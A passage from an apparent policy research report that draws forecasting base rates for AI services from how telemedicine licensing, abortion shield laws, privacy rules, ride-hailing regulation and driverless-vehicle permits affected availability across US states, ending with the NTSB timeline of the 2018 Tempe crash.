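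Universal recognition loosens licensing rules the most, and the evidence for it is more favourable, though there is less of it. *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?* (Oh and Kleiner, 2025) compared Idaho, Montana and South Dakota, which adopted it for doctors from 2019 onwards, with eight other states that had joined the doctors' compact in the same year. In the three states, more residents reported having a personal doctor and fewer reported skipping a visit because of cost. Routine check-ups did not clearly change. Doctors did not move to these states in larger numbers, but more doctors practised in two or more states.

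Iowa, Utah and Wyoming had adopted universal recognition for other occupations but not for doctors. When Oh and Kleiner added those states to the treated group, the effects were no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the effects came from recognising doctors' licences. They also found no clear effect in four states that had joined the compact a year later, three of which recognised outside licences only for people who moved in. A residency condition removes most of the benefit for telemedicine, since a doctor who treats patients by video has no reason to move.

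The main weakness of this evidence is that most states that adopted universal recognition did so in 2020 and 2021, when temporary waivers had the same effect in nearly every other state. Three thinly populated states are also a limited basis for a forecast about Florida or Illinois.

### The pandemic: relaxed rules and a surge in demand

When the pandemic began, the pattern in Medicare reversed. Vakkalanka and colleagues found that the odds of an out-of-state telehealth visit were lower in compact states than elsewhere (odds ratio 0.74). The waivers may have erased compact members' advantage by giving every state what members already had. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, but it doesn't explain why members fell behind.

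Another result in the same study suggests that the 0.74 partly reflects other differences between states. States that relaxed their licensing rules during the pandemic also had lower odds of out-of-state telehealth, with a ratio of 0.83. Relaxing the rules is unlikely to have reduced it, and because almost every state relaxed them, the few that did not were probably unusual in other ways. The 95% interval around 0.74 is narrow (0.72 to 0.75), but with 141 million encounters it would be narrow whatever caused the difference. It accounts for chance variation among visits but not for the small number of states, about fifty, being compared.

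Mehrotra and colleagues examined all traditional Medicare claims up to June 2021 and found that out-of-state telemedicine visits fell 61%, from a peak of 451,086 in April 2020 to 175,545 in June 2021. Because most waivers were still in force throughout, patients' return to in-person visits explains the fall better than any licensing rule does. Total telemedicine visits fell even faster, so the out-of-state share rose from 4.5% to 5.6%.

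When licensing waivers let patients see clinicians nationwide by telemedicine, those who saw one out of state mostly lived near a state line or already knew the clinician. In the first half of 2021, a third of telemedicine patients lived within 15 miles of a state line, and they accounted for 57% of the out-of-state visits. In Washington, DC, 38.5% of telemedicine visits were with out-of-state clinicians, nearly all of them in Maryland or Virginia. The out-of-state share was 25.6% in Wyoming and 1.0% in California. About 63% of out-of-state visits followed an earlier in-person visit with the same clinician.

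Koumpias and colleagues studied mental health care, which suits video well because it needs little physical examination. They used claims from about two million commercially insured patients in three metropolitan areas that cross state lines, centred on Chicago, Davenport and St Louis. All the patients had a COVID-19 diagnosis at some point between 2019 and 2021. After states waived their licensing rules, the share of mental health visits that were out-of-state telehealth rose by 1,680%.

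That rise was also less than one percentage point of all mental health visits. Before April 2020, about 5 in every 10,000 of these visits were telehealth visits with an out-of-state provider. The estimated increase was 84 in every 10,000, which is 1,680% of the starting level but 0.84% of all visits. A forecaster who wants to know how many people will use a service needs the second figure, because a percentage increase from a very low base doesn't carry over to a higher one. For example, applying a 1,680% rise to a service that 10% of clinics already use would give 178% of clinics, which is impossible.

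Neither number isolates the waivers' effect. All five states in the study waived their licensing rules, which left no state for comparison, so the estimate is the change from before April 2020 to after. It therefore includes the effects of people's fear of infection, clinic closures and insurers' new willingness to pay for video. The researchers acknowledge that this probably overstates the waivers' importance. Their model also estimates that the out-of-state share of telehealth visits fell by 114%, which is a reason to be wary of it, since a share can't fall by more than 100%.

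The study does have a proper comparison for a second rule, which required patients to have an existing relationship with a doctor before using telehealth. Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Wisconsin also dropped this rule, while Illinois kept it. Compared with Illinois, the four states saw no statistically significant change in out-of-state telehealth as a share of all mental health visits. The share of out-of-state visits held by video rose by nearly six percentage points, but the increase came from patients already seeing the provider. New patients, for whom the states had relaxed the rule, showed no significant increase.

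Comparing out-of-state telehealth with in-state telehealth, which never needed a licensing waiver, gives a rough way to separate the effect of licensing from that of demand. According to earlier research that Koumpias and colleagues cite, out-of-state telehealth visits rose from about 0.1% of all visits in 2019 to 0.8% in 2020, while their share of telehealth fell from 8% to 5%. These figures imply that telehealth as a whole grew from about 1.25% of visits to 16%, with in-state telehealth growing about thirteenfold and out-of-state telehealth about eightfold. The waivers made the out-of-state growth legal, but in-state telehealth grew even faster without them, which suggests that demand and payment rules drove most of the out-of-state growth.

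### When the waivers lapsed

The end of the waivers is a better natural experiment than their start, because states ended them at different times. In *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023) used claims from the insurer Elevance Health to compare patients in Colorado, Maine and Wisconsin, whose waivers expired in mid-2021, with patients in California, Georgia, Indiana, New Hampshire and New York, whose waivers continued for at least another year.

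Researchers identified 55,845 pairs of a patient and an out-of-state clinician who had met at least twice, at least once by telemedicine, while every state's waiver was active. They then checked whether each pair had a visit in the year after July 2021. Where the waiver had expired, the odds of a visit were 0.76 times the odds in other states. The ratio was 0.65 both for pairs who had met four or more times and for pairs who lived more than 200 miles apart.

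Converting that into a share of patients requires a baseline. If half the pairs would have met again with the waiver in place, an odds ratio of 0.76 means that about 43% did so without it. If 70% would have met again, about 64% did. In both cases, most pairs that would have met again still did after the rule came back. Bressman and colleagues suggest that many clinicians did not know the rule had changed.

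Some subgroup results support the idea that licensing caused the drop. Patients whose clinician held a licence in their state were no less likely to continue. But only 262 of these patient-clinician pairs involved a patient in the three states whose waivers had expired, too few to rule out a modest fall. Mental health relationships also continued at the same rate, perhaps because therapists and patients were more determined to keep going.

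One result fits the licensing explanation less well. The waivers concerned telemedicine, and patients could still legally travel to a doctor in another state, yet the odds of an in-person visit fell more (odds ratio 0.73) than the odds of a telemedicine visit (0.90). Bressman and colleagues conclude that patients stopped seeing the doctor altogether. That is plausible if patients needed video visits between in-person ones to keep the relationship going. Some patients might also have stopped anyway because of distance. In the states whose waivers expired, 59.5% of patient-doctor pairs lived more than 500 miles apart, compared with 40.1% in the others. The researchers adjusted for distance but acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they could not measure.

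### Shield laws: providers beyond a strict state's reach

After the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision let states ban abortion, many did. Several states that permit it passed shield laws, which protect their clinicians from legal consequences for mailing abortion pills to patients in states that prohibit it.

Clinicians began prescribing abortion pills across state lines under shield laws in July 2023. The Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025* (2026) counts 14,870 abortions under shield laws in December 2025. That was 54% of telehealth abortions, and telehealth accounted for 29% of all abortions that month, so about one in six abortions nationally took place under shield laws. In states with total bans, nearly all the abortions the society counted were prescribed under shield laws.

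The society estimated 22% of the 2025 figures because some providers did not report. Its count includes pills that providers sent but patients may not have taken, and leaves out pills that people obtained outside the formal health system. The number appears to have levelled off, since Good Morning America reported an average of nearly 15,000 a month for the first half of 2025.

Some of this use replaced travel. Guttmacher Institute's *New Guttmacher Analysis Shows that as Access to Telehealth Abortion Increased* (2026) reports that travel between states for abortion fell as telehealth access grew. So in a strict state, some use of a remote service can replace trips residents were already making across the border, rather than being new use.

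States with abortion bans have turned to the courts, with little success so far. In its *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*, the Louisiana Department of Justice asks the Supreme Court to hear a case that Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama want to bring against New York, Massachusetts and California. The plaintiffs say shield laws interfere with their right to regulate abortion within their borders. The states with shield laws say they are protecting clinicians who comply with the law where they practise. Runnels (2026) reports in *Texas drops abortion pill suits against out-of-state providers* that Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, dropped two suits against out-of-state providers on November 20, 2026, and that his elected successor has promised not to continue such cases.

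A federal rule could do more than any of these suits, because it would reach the provider as well as the patient. In May 2026 a federal appeals court barred the mailing of mifepristone, one of the two drugs in the usual abortion regimen. NPR's *Despite state bans, abortions have almost doubled. The reason?* (2026) describes the response of a Massachusetts organisation that ships pills to about 3,500 patients a month. Patients could get a refund, wait, or take the second drug alone, which some studies suggest is less effective and which has more side effects. The vast majority chose the second drug. The Supreme Court temporarily blocked the ruling, and the appeals court heard further arguments in September. Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reports that the judges questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue.

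Shield laws are an extreme case. Patients wanted the service urgently, it could be delivered by mail, and other states' governments were willing to defend its providers. Few AI services will have all three advantages. But the case shows that use can be substantial in a state while a ban is in force, which a forecast of availability alone would miss.

### Privacy rules and health records

Licensing rules limit who may provide a service, while privacy rules limit what a provider may do with information. Two studies of health records reached opposite conclusions about privacy rules.

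In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2009) studied whether state privacy laws slowed hospitals' switch from paper to electronic medical records. States differed in how far they restricted hospitals from disclosing patient information, and Miller and Tucker estimated that restrictive laws cut adoption by about a quarter. They argue that a shared system becomes more valuable as more hospitals join it. If privacy law stops hospitals from exchanging records, each hospital gains less from its neighbours' adoption and has less reason to adopt.

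In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (2016), Idris Adjerid and colleagues studied health information exchanges, through which doctors and hospitals share records electronically. Privacy rules alone tended to hold exchanges back. But among states that offered incentives for exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent had a net increase in working exchanges. Consent rules may have reassured patients and providers enough for the incentives to work.

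The two findings are compatible. A privacy rule adds a burden but can also remove an objection, so its net effect depends on whether organisations have another reason to go ahead, such as public money. If a state starts requiring consent before a hospital uses an AI tool, a forecaster should therefore check whether the state also pays hospitals to adopt one. On this evidence, the consent rule should reduce adoption where there is no such funding and may raise it where there is.

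### Base rates for a forecast

The telemedicine record gives starting points for forecasts in four situations. The estimates in the last column are judgements based on the studies, and a forecaster should adjust them for each service.

| Situation | Evidence | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A state eases a rule while demand stays the same | Odds ratio of 2.24 for the doctors' compact (Vakkalanka and colleagues); no detectable effect for the nurses' compact (Knee Regulatory Research Center) | Multiply the odds of use by 1.5 |
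| A state eases a rule as demand surges | Out-of-state telehealth grew about eightfold and in-state telehealth about thirteenfold (Koumpias and colleagues, citing earlier research) | Take the growth of the same service where the rule never applied, and use about 60% of it |
| A rule returns after people have started using the service | Odds ratio of 0.76 for any visit and 0.90 for telemedicine (Bressman and colleagues) | Multiply the odds of continued use by 0.75 to 0.9 in the first year |
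| A strict state bans a service and another state protects its providers | 14,870 abortions a month under shield laws (Society of Family Planning) | Estimate use directly from demand, and don't assume it is zero |

The 1.5 in the first row is the geometric mean of 1, which means no effect, and 2.24. It changes the forecast little when a service is rare. If 4% of a state's clinics would otherwise use an out-of-state service, easing the rule would raise the forecast to about 5.9%. The second row matters most for AI, because demand for some AI services is growing quickly. A forecaster using that row would look first at how fast a service spreads in states that never restricted it.

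The third row probably overstates how much people would keep using an AI service after a state reinstated a rule. Telemedicine involved many thousands of clinicians, some of whom didn't know that their waivers had lapsed, and a state could hardly check them all. But a single company may run an AI medical service for the whole country, and its lawyers would know when a permission expired. A state that ends an AI prescribing pilot, for example, could stop the official service in a day. Residents' response would depend on whether another product could do the same job.

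The difference also affects the first row, but in the other direction. Every doctor who wants to work across state lines has to apply for a licence, and most never do. A software company needs permission only once in each state and can then serve everyone there, so easing a rule could have a larger effect on an AI service than it had on doctors. Telemedicine studies can't show how much larger that effect would be.

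## Ride-hailing: launches, withdrawals and returns

Uber and Lyft often launched first and sought permission afterwards, whereas doctors generally waited for states to relax licensing rules before treating patients across state lines. The companies' apps connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars, which most city taxi rules did not allow for. Cities typically required a scarce permit for each cab, set the fares and checked drivers' backgrounds. The two companies ran into such rules in dozens of places within a few years, so their history gives a rough idea of how long a strict rule can keep a popular service out.

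### Launching before the law allowed it

Uber began in 2010 by connecting riders with professional limousine drivers. It grew quickly only after it introduced UberX, which let people without a professional licence drive for it. *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (Paik, Kang and Seamans, 2019) recorded when UberX reached 208 American markets. Of these launches, 90% came between the summers of 2013 and 2015. A launch team usually spent about eight weeks in a city, and sometimes as little as four days. Uber typically did not ask the local government for permission first. In December 2014 a regional manager told the researchers that the taxi industry's political strength played no part in deciding where to launch, because Uber expected hostility everywhere.

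Local taxi rules therefore had little influence on when Uber arrived. City governments were also slow to react. *Uber Politics*, a doctoral dissertation (Rosebrook 2019), reports that Atlanta was a year into a review of its taxi rules when Uber started there in mid-2012, but the review did not consider ride-hailing. The city still had no ride-hailing rules in 2015, when a state law removed its power to adopt them.

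Fines did little to stop the companies. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report by two labour advocacy groups, describes how Pennsylvania's regulator sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million in 2017, less than $30 per violation. In Miami-Dade County, drivers for the two companies received nearly 5,000 citations in two years, and both companies promised to pay the fines. Officials in Philadelphia ordered rides through the app to catch drivers and impounded their cars, but ten months later Uber was still operating illegally there, with more than 12,000 drivers.

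Uber also evaded enforcement with a tool called Greyball, which used data from the app to identify officials and limit their ability to book rides. Portland's transport bureau found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers during 16 days of illegal operation. R Street (2018), a free-market think tank with very different politics from the labour groups, gives a similar account of Uber's general approach, in which the company ignored an early order, built support among its riders and did the same elsewhere.

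Paik and colleagues found that Lyft often left when a city told it to, whereas Uber stayed, partly because it had more money for court appeals. When Houston adopted rules in 2014, Lyft suspended its service, while Uber stayed and spent the next two years pressing the city to drop its fingerprint checks. This suggests that AI forecasts should consider which company is deciding as well as what the rule requires, because a well-funded company can afford a long legal fight.

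### Changing the law as part of the business plan

Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, gave this strategy its usual name. A regulatory entrepreneur is a company that makes changing the law an important part of its business plan. Pollman and Barry describe companies that operate in legal grey areas, grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond, and then mobilise their users for political support, as well as lobbying in the ordinary way. They think the strategy suits well-funded businesses that can grow quickly and have close connections with their users.

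In a 2016 draft, Barry and Pollman contrast this with ordinary corporate lobbying. American carmakers have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, but nobody founded those companies on a plan to repeal laws that made carmaking illegal. Traditional lobbyists also prefer to work quietly, while Uber tried to make its disputes as public as possible. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the company in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that predicted a 25-minute wait for a car and directed riders to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan that July but imposed a cap in August 2018.

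Critics object mainly to how the companies won. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the result "challenger capture". Regulatory capture usually means that an established industry controls its regulator, but here Uber, a newcomer, disregarded the old rules and then largely won the contest over the new ones. Riders and drivers had little power of their own, so they depended on Uber or its opponents to represent them. Drivers gained less than riders, and their court challenges over pay and employment status had not succeeded by 2018.

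Borkholder and colleagues argue that the companies threatened to withdraw a popular service to create local crises that would make state legislators step in. Emails they obtained indicate that Uber wrote or helped write the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. The researchers' groups campaign for drivers' rights, but this part of their argument is based on public records.

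*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends the practice as a source of democratic feedback, against critics such as Abbey Stemler, who sees platforms' political campaigns as a threat to deliberative democracy. Launching early has the advantage that voters can judge a service better once they have used it. But it also lets a company choose what its users hear about the dispute, as the 25-minute wait in New York illustrates.

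For a forecaster, the legitimacy of the strategy matters less than how often it works. Uber and Airbnb are well known because they survived. Barry and Pollman also mention Napster and Aereo, which offered music and television over the internet and went bankrupt. Both lost under federal copyright law, so neither could turn to a friendlier state. In Ohio in 2015, a group spent more than $20 million on a failed campaign to legalise marijuana under a plan that would have given its backers the sole right to grow it.

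### Which cities banned the service

Taxi companies opposed Uber and Lyft nearly everywhere, yet only some cities banned them. Paik and colleagues used data from 2011 to 2015 to test whether local politics explained the difference. They expected long-serving mayors who faced little risk of losing to have closer ties to local taxi firms and less reason to worry about annoyed riders.

The results broadly supported the prediction that cities whose politicians faced less competition would be more likely to ban ride-hailing. They also broadly supported the predictions that this link would be weaker in large cities, where riders can organise more easily, and in cities with high unemployment, where driving work is more valuable to voters. No mayoral election in the data fell between Uber's arrival and the city's first response, so Uber's arrival can't have changed who was mayor when the city responded.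 Cities with long-serving mayors may still differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

The research explains why cities banned the service but does not measure how much the bans reduced ridership. Philadelphia's 12,000 drivers suggest that a ban might reduce use very little unless officials can enforce it. The research is also a reason to consider elections when estimating whether a state will ban a popular consumer AI service or keep an existing ban.

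### How long the service stayed away

Sometimes a rule did stop the service. The table lists six well-known cases, with approximate dates. The companies had not been able to start in upstate New York, so the delay there is measured from mid-2014, the middle of the two years in which UberX reached most American markets.

| Place | Main obstacle | Service stopped | Service began or resumed | Months without it |
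|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon | City taxi permits | December 2014 | Spring 2015 | 4 |
| San Antonio, Texas | City checks on drivers | April 2015 | October 2015 | 6 |
| Nevada | Court order against unlicensed service | November 2014 | September 2015 | 10 |
| Austin, Texas | City fingerprint checks | May 2016 | May 2017 | 12 |
| Alaska | State demand for workers' compensation payments | Early 2015 | June 2017 | 27 |
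| Upstate New York | No state law allowing it | Not yet started | June 2017 | 36 |

Austin required ride-hailing drivers to pass a fingerprint check. Paik and colleagues report that the results could take four to eight weeks, compared with two to four days for Uber's own background check. Long waits make it hard to recruit the many part-time drivers the service needs. Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on a ballot measure to replace the city's rules. Voters kept the rules, and both companies left two days later, on May 9, 2016. In May 2017 the Texas legislature passed a law that overrode Austin's rules and required no fingerprints, and the companies came back.

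Alaska's labour department told Uber in 2015 that it could not operate without paying workers' compensation taxes as an employer. The company returned after a 2017 law established that its drivers were not employees. In Portland, Uber launched illegally in 2014, then agreed to suspend its service for several months while the city wrote new rules, according to Mobility Lab. Borkholder and colleagues date the weeks of illegal service to December 2015, which is probably a mistake for 2014.

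The median of the six delays is 11 months, halfway between Nevada's 10 and Austin's 12. The three city disputes have a median of 6 months, and the three state ones have a median of 27. The state cases are the closer match for AI, because the rules in question are mostly state laws. Across those three cases, the service was absent for a total of 73 months, or about six years, and started three times. That is one start for every two years of absence, or roughly a 40% chance of launch per year.

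Selection biases these figures in both directions. Journalists and researchers pay more attention to places where a company left dramatically or a legislature stepped in than to the many cities where Uber launched despite the taxi rules and never stopped, so that riders had no delay. Among all cities with strict taxi rules, the median delay is probably close to zero. But every case in the table ended with the service available, so we can't use the table to estimate the chance that a rule keeps a service out for good. Including companies like Napster, which never got the law they needed, would lengthen the average considerably.

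Ride-hailing was available in some states well before a law legalised it. Uber and Lyft entered Colorado in September 2013, and the state passed its law nine months later. The gap lasted from January 2013 to April 2015 in Maryland and about three years in Georgia. Passengers could book rides for most of that time. A forecaster who dated availability from the legalising law would put Georgia's launch about three years too late.

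### How states overrode their cities

Almost every state eventually passed a law on ride-hailing. Rosebrook lists the first one in each state up to 2018:

| Year | States passing their first ride-hailing law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 | 2 |
| 2015 | 26 | 28 |
| 2016 | 14 | 42 |
| 2017 | 6 | 48 |
| 2018 | 1 | 49 |

Of these 49 states, 38 overrode local rules, four gave regulation to a state utilities commission, and seven did neither. Using a slightly different classification, Borkholder and colleagues counted a similar total of 41 states that had removed some or all local power by January 2018. Cities did not always lose their power in the year their state passed its first law. Texas passed its first law in 2015 but did not override Austin until 2017.

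New York is hard to classify. Rosebrook counts it among the 38, but its law let large cities and counties opt out, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. New York City also kept its own rules, including the later cap. The Mercatus Center cites an April 2017 poll in which at least 72% of respondents in every region of the state favoured ride-hailing, so a county that opted out would have gone against most of its voters.

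States moved this quickly partly because the companies presented ride-hailing as an insurance problem. A driver's personal car insurance usually did not cover paid trips, and states already regulated insurance. In spring 2015 Uber and Lyft agreed with major insurers on who would cover each stage of a trip. Legislators could then pass bills that both industries supported, and these usually included other provisions the companies wanted. Laws in 42 states exempted the companies from the rules for common carriers, the legal category that includes taxis. About half the states also declared that drivers were not employees.

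Airbnb, which lists homes for short stays, used a similar approach in the same years with a different result. Fewer than half the states had passed laws on short-term rentals by 2018, and most of those left cities in charge, because land use is traditionally a local matter. Rosebrook concludes that a company does best when it can define its issue as one that the friendlier level of government already regulates. An AI company would follow that pattern by arguing that safety testing of models is a national security matter and therefore belongs to Congress.

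Copying between states also helped. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates draft bills to state legislators, distributed one on ride-hailing in October 2014. Rosebrook notes that Colorado's law is nearly identical to it. Colorado passed its law in June 2014, so the council may have based its draft on Colorado's text.

Rosebrook did not find strong evidence that party control, lobbying or local autonomy predicted how soon a state acted. Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, found that states with greater regulatory freedom legalised ride-hailing sooner after it appeared. States that regulate lightly may have fewer old rules to rewrite and fewer objections to a new industry, which would also make them likely to accommodate a new AI service early.

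Oregon was the only state without a statewide ride-hailing law at the end of 2018. A bill to override Portland's rules was pending in 2017 when the *New York Times* revealed Uber's Greyball tool. Mobility Lab says the revelation effectively killed the bill. Uber had won over legislators in other states despite launching illegally, but in Oregon it lost a law it wanted because it had deceived officials.

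### Road deaths

Because Uber and Lyft launched before regulators had examined them, researchers could measure ride-hailing's effects on safety only after millions of people were using it. The best-known evidence of harm is *The Cost of Convenience* (2020), in which Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared fatal traffic accidents in American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived. They used a form of difference-in-differences, relying on the staggered launches to separate the service's effect from national trends. Fatal accidents and deaths rose by about 3%, for pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. They also found more driving and more congestion, which would explain the increase. If the same rise applied to about 35,000 road deaths a year, it would mean roughly 1,000 more.

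Greenwood and Wattal reached a more favourable result in 2017. According to Paik and colleagues, the pair found that UberX's arrival in California was strongly associated with fewer alcohol-related driving deaths. They estimated that a complete national rollout would save about 500 lives a year.

The two findings suggest opposite conclusions about whether ride-hailing makes roads safer, but both could be true, since the service could reduce drunk driving while adding enough traffic to raise total deaths. Studies based on launch dates treat a city with a few hundred rides a day the same as one with many thousands. Uber also reached the largest and richest markets first, and traffic there might have changed differently from traffic elsewhere even without it. The net effect on road deaths remains uncertain.

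Forty-eight states had passed ride-hailing laws by January 2018, before this research could influence them much. If an AI service spreads as quickly, legislators will probably write the first laws with similarly little evidence about harm, and a few prominent accidents may matter more than any study.

### Which AI services could do the same

Three conditions made it practical for Uber and Lyft to launch first. Many people used the service and would notice if it disappeared. Penalties were small compared with what the companies stood to gain. The companies needed only drivers willing to sign up in a city, not depots or vehicles of their own.

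Consumer chatbots meet the first condition best. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day, or relies on a general chatbot for medical questions, might well write to a legislator to keep it. Software that an insurer uses to review claims has no such supporters, because the people it affects did not choose it and may not know about it. A triage tool has a few attached users in each clinic, but clinics are licensed and cautious, and would share the legal risk of using a banned product.

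Pennsylvania's settlement cost Uber less than $30 per violation, while AI companies face up to $20,000 under Colorado's new AI act and $500,000 under Minnesota's ban on nude-image tools. The gap is smaller in practice, at least at first, because Colorado will probably start enforcing its act slowly. The form of the penalty also matters, since Uber kept operating despite thousands of citations in Pennsylvania and Florida but stopped in Nevada when a judge ordered it to.

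A chatbot needs even less physical presence than ride-hailing did, since it has no local drivers for the police to stop. A robotaxi company, by contrast, usually has to put its own expensive vehicles on the street, where police can impound them, and it cannot spread the risk among thousands of part-time drivers. It should therefore be much more likely than Uber was to wait for permission.

Uber and Lyft's main opponents were cities, which they could ask state legislatures to overrule. This was another advantage that AI companies mostly lack. A company that objects to a state's AI law has to persuade that state's own legislators or go to Congress, which has twice dropped proposals to preempt such laws. Nevada, Alaska and upstate New York, where the obstacle was state law, are therefore better guides for AI than Austin.

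The 40% yearly launch chance from those three cases is a reasonable starting point for a popular consumer AI service that a state law actually keeps out. At that rate, the chance that the service is still absent is 60% after one year, 36% after two and about 22% after three. About half that yearly chance seems more realistic for a tool sold to hospitals or insurers, which has no large group of users to campaign for it, though this is a judgement and not a measured rate. If the company could launch without permission and the state is unlikely to get a court order quickly, the forecaster should first estimate the chance that the company launches, and apply the 40% figure only to the cases where it doesn't.

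## Driverless vehicles: where companies tested and when service began

Driverless vehicles are the AI product with the longest record under differing state rules. Companies have tested them on public roads for more than a decade, and in 2020 one opened a paid taxi service without human drivers. Companies with driverless fleets have more reason to wait for permission than Uber's ride-hailing business had.

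Most of these vehicles can drive themselves only within a mapped area and in suitable weather. Companies usually test with an operator in the driver's seat, then test with nobody there, and then carry passengers or freight for money. States differ mainly in what they require of a company before it moves to the next stage.

### Federal rules for vehicles, state rules for roads

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for new vehicles. States license drivers and regulate how people use vehicles on the road. Cities manage curbs and local streets, but some states have barred them from regulating driverless vehicles directly, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department.

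The federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, but a driverless car's software is both equipment and driver. Federal regulators could have settled the matter by setting a standard for the software, but they did not. In 2019 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked developers only for voluntary safety self-assessments, and 16 companies had submitted one, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). California alone had approved 62 testing permits by January of that year. Buckley and colleagues report that Congress has still not passed any of several bills on the subject, which leaves most of the decisions to the states.

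Federal standards still constrain vehicles with unusual designs. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, opened a robotaxi service in Las Vegas in September 2025. Nevada did not object, but rides were free because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and Zoox needed a further federal exemption before it could charge. Companies that add sensors and software to ordinary cars avoid this problem, so state rules matter more for most robotaxis.

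### Arizona, California and Texas

Arizona regulated automated vehicles by executive order. In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey let companies test and operate them with or without a person inside, as long as someone, on board or remote, could direct the vehicle if necessary. Companies did not have to apply. A second order, on March 1, 2018, required companies running cars with nobody inside to send the state transport department a written statement that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely after a failure, and were properly registered and insured. Companies with an operator in the car did not have to send anything. The statement was due within 60 days after testing began, and the department had no process for checking it.

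California adopted its first testing rules in September 2014 and extended them to driverless operation in April 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and deployment to the public. To test with an operator, a company has had to train its operators, first try the system in controlled conditions, report crashes, and report every year how often the software or the operator ended automated driving. It could not charge passengers during these tests. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport for hire and collects quarterly reports.

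Those yearly counts gave the public a rare measure of how testing was going, but critics cited by the NTSB noted that a developer could improve its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. California's newest rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, focus on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they also require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for an ordinary car and a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Police can now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law.

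Texas passed a permissive law in 2017. According to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*, automated vehicles had to comply with state and federal law, carry a recording device, and be registered and insured. The state issued no special permit, and cities could not add their own rules.

Texas tightened its rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies operating commercially to get state authorisation. The act took effect on September 1, 2025, but the state could not enforce the authorisation requirement until May 28, 2026, ninety days after the final rules, according to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* by the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The department then opened a public complaint process (TxDMV, 2026).

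The new Texas conditions, as described in Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026), are largely the same as the old ones, with an added requirement that a vehicle be able to reach a safe state after a system failure. Companies also file plans for how police and firefighters should deal with their vehicles. By February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed plans from 16 companies.

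Authorisation also gave Texas information it had lacked. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reports that Tesla registered 42 vehicles and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, registered 577. Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025, the month the governor signed the law, and ran it for almost a year before the state could require authorisation. A forecast that treated the signing date as the start of the new rules would have been eleven months too early.

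### Uber's move to Arizona and the death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. It planned to run 16, each with two employees in the front seats. Uber argued that it needed no permit because its employees were monitoring the cars, and California's rules covered only vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person" (Somerville and Sage, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). It compared its cars to Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit.

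California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars about a week after the pilot began. On December 22 Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). Governor Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California's "burdensome" laws.

Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest relocation in the history of driverless vehicles, but it was small and expanded a programme that had been testing there since August 2016. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, counted three Volvos on the truck carrying Uber's cars. Emails released later showed that the governor's staff had worked closely with the company. ABC15 reports that the public had not been told about the August tests, while the governor's office called the story of secret testing completely false.

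Uber was also back in California within three months. Associated Press' *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017) reports that the state gave it a permit in March 2017 for two Volvos and 48 backup drivers. Uber got the permit quickly, so the permit was probably not much of an obstacle. Uber had objected to needing one, and it could keep testing in Arizona in the meantime. Most of the cars' later testing took place outside California, and by early 2018 Uber's fleet had driven one test route in Tempe, next to Phoenix, about 50,000 times.

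On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | With every change of class, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also had no way to expect a pedestrian outside a crosswalk |
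| 1.2 seconds | The software concluded that a collision was imminent, then held back the brakes for one second, as its designers intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms |
| 0.2 seconds | It was too late to avoid the crash, and the design did not allow emergency braking merely to soften one |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

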